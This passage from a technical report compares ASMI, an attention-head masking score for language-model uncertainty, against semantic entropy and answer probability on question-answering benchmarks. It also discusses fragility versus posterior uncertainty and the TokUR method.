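| ASMI with the weighting | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

On the three tasks with supplied text, the weighted score outperformed semantic entropy on CoQA (0.52 against 0.46) and BabiQA and matched it on SQuAD. On closed-book questions it did worse (0.66 against 0.72), and the answer's probability, which needs no extra computation, did as well as semantic entropy. Across four models and these three tasks, the best version of ASMI matched or beat the strongest of 17 competitors in eight of twelve cases, significantly in three, and was significantly worse in the other four. These results may be slightly optimistic because Kim and colleagues chose the layer from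 four depths by its average ratio.

The method is most useful for answers the model already considers probable. On BabiQA, which asks simple questions about short stories, 16.0 percent of the more probable half of the answers were wrong. After discarding the more fragile half of those, 5.6 percent of the rest were wrong, compared with 9.2 percent when discarding by entropy. On CoQA, the error fell from 13.6 to 7.2 percent, compared with 10.8 percent using entropy. On TriviaQA, entropy was slightly better. In one BabiQA story, the model confidently answered that someone was in the bedroom, while a minority of the masked passes gave the correct answer, the garden.

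The entropy of the 40 averaged predictions ranked answers almost exactly as the entropy of one ordinary pass did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97, so averaging over the masks added almost nothing by itself. On supplied text, the unweighted mutual information did not rank answers significantly better than entropy, but the weighted score did. Much of the ranking advantage therefore depends on discounting differences in wording.

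### Fragility and posterior uncertainty

Kim and colleagues interpret their score as a measure of fragility, meaning that a prediction depends on a particular path through the attention heads, rather than as posterior uncertainty. Like the sensitivity that post hoc dropout measures, fragility is a property of one fitted network, whereas posterior variance measures how predictions vary across all the weight settings that fit the training data. A prediction can therefore be fragile even when the data establish it beyond doubt, if only one head retrieves the fact, and it can be robust but wrong if many heads support it.

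On BabiQA, masking heads hardly changed the answers of Llama-2-7B, so right and wrong answers had almost the same score, near zero. The weighted score's rejection ratio was 0.27, against 0.58 for the answer's probability. On TriviaQA, masking changed the predictions easily, but these changes added no information about errors beyond the model's own probabilities. When Kim and colleagues removed two or more of the heads on which particular tokens depended most, the uncertain tokens changed more often on TriviaQA than on any task with supplied text.

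They attribute the difference to where the information comes from. Attention heads carry information from a supplied text to the answer, so a weak path may mean that the answer lacks support. Facts learned in pretraining reside largely in the feed-forward layers, and heads extract them whether the underlying knowledge is strong or weak. To test this explanation, they removed the passages from SQuAD. The weighted score trailed the probability of the answer by 0.054 without the passages, a significant gap, and by 0.034 with them, which was not significant. The confidence intervals of the two gaps overlap widely, so the test supports the explanation only weakly.

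Kim and colleagues describe TokUR, a 2025 method that estimates uncertainty token by token as a language model reasons. TokUR adds random noise to the weight matrices of the attention layers and still treats the noisy copies as samples from a posterior over the parameters. This avoids the objection that dropout's samples lie on a fixed grid of masks around one weight vector, since noise can move every weight in any direction. But the noise represents a posterior only if its size and shape match the range of weights that the training data allow. This is hard to check because, as Liang and colleagues point out, the parameters of large language models are often inaccessible and too numerous for the usual approximations.
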